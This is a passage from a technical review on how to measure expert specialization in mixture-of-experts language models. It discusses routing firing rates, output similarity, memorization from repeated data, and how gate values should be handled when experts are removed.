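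These results are compatible, because an ordinary model could be less specialized than is ideal. A moderate increase in specialization would then improve it, and a large one would harm it. The results from Lv and colleagues fit this pattern, since every value of $\alpha$ they tried up to 1 was better than using no loss.

The studies also changed more than specialization. Muon changed the updates to nearly every weight matrix, so the lower loss need not have come from the more specialized experts. Widening the balancing scope removed a constraint on the router, which may have improved predictions and specialization separately. The same objection applies to new losses that affect the experts or the router in several ways.

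The study of repeated data shows most clearly that a worse model can score higher on a measure of expert specialization. With more repetition, removing experts hurt performance more, especially in models with many experts, but mixtures of experts are also prone to overfit repeated data. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of a network during training, made removing experts less harmful. An expert can therefore become indispensable by memorizing training text, which does not help the model with new text.

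*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that models with structurally different routing reached equivalent quality. In the task-routing experiments, experts clearly matched tasks, but this improved accuracy slightly at most, usually when there were more experts.

### What firing rates reveal about an expert

Comparing how often experts fire in different domains shows what the router distinguishes. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* recorded the routing of a 35-billion-parameter model on encyclopedia text and code, then compared the 64 most active experts for each domain in every layer. The two sets overlapped by 16% on average, well below the 25% expected by chance, so the router treated the two domains very differently. The difference was larger in deeper layers.

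This is strong evidence of assignment specialization, but experts with separate sets of tokens can still compute the same function, as in the earlier example with code and prose. An expert that fires equally in every domain would also look unspecialized in a comparison of domains, although the model may depend on it heavily. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* cites a study in which two to five experts took 14% to 70% of the routing weight whatever the domain.

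A low firing rate does not show that an expert is unimportant. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) masked the least-used experts, let each token choose replacements, and compared the results with masking 20 random groups of other experts that handled the same share of the traffic. Across eight models and two training budgets, the increase in loss from masking the least-used experts was always within or above the range for the random groups. Relative to the traffic they handled, rarely used experts were therefore at least as valuable as the others.

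One possible reason is that fewer tokens suit a specialist. In the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), experts that represented more features separately fired less often overall but usually much more often when one of those features was present.

### What similarity and removal reveal

Comparing experts' outputs on the same tokens tests more directly whether they compute different things. If the outputs are almost identical in both length and direction, the experts are interchangeable on those tokens. A low cosine similarity is harder to interpret because it does not depend on length. Experts whose outputs have shrunk almost to zero can appear highly specialized because those outputs still point in unrelated directions left over from the random initial weights.

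Removing an expert tests whether the trained model depends on it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing just three of the thousands of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B significantly raised the model's perplexity. Experts can therefore differ greatly in importance even when their load is balanced.

The effect of removing an expert also depends on what happens to the remaining gate values. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) compares several ways of computing them. Suppose three identical experts each output $(1, 0)$, with gate values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the layer adds $(1, 0)$. Removing the first expert without changing the other gate values halves the layer's output to $(0.5, 0)$. Dividing the remaining values by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the layer adds $(1, 0)$ as before. A redundant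 expert can therefore seem important just because removing it shrinks the layer's output.

A removal test should compute gate values by the same rule used in training, so rescaling is not always right. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use the raw routing scores as gate values, so the selected experts' values sum to less than 1 even in normal use. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would make the layer's output larger than it ever was in training. Small gate values raise a similar doubt about the removal tests on DeepSeekMoE.

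Removing experts one at a time can also make them seem less important than they are. If two experts are identical and the router can substitute one for the other, removing one changes nothing, but removing both can ruin the output. Masking all the routed experts in a layer, as Jin and colleagues did, avoids this problem within that layer. If the output barely changes, the model depends little on any of those experts, however evenly the router divides tokens among them.
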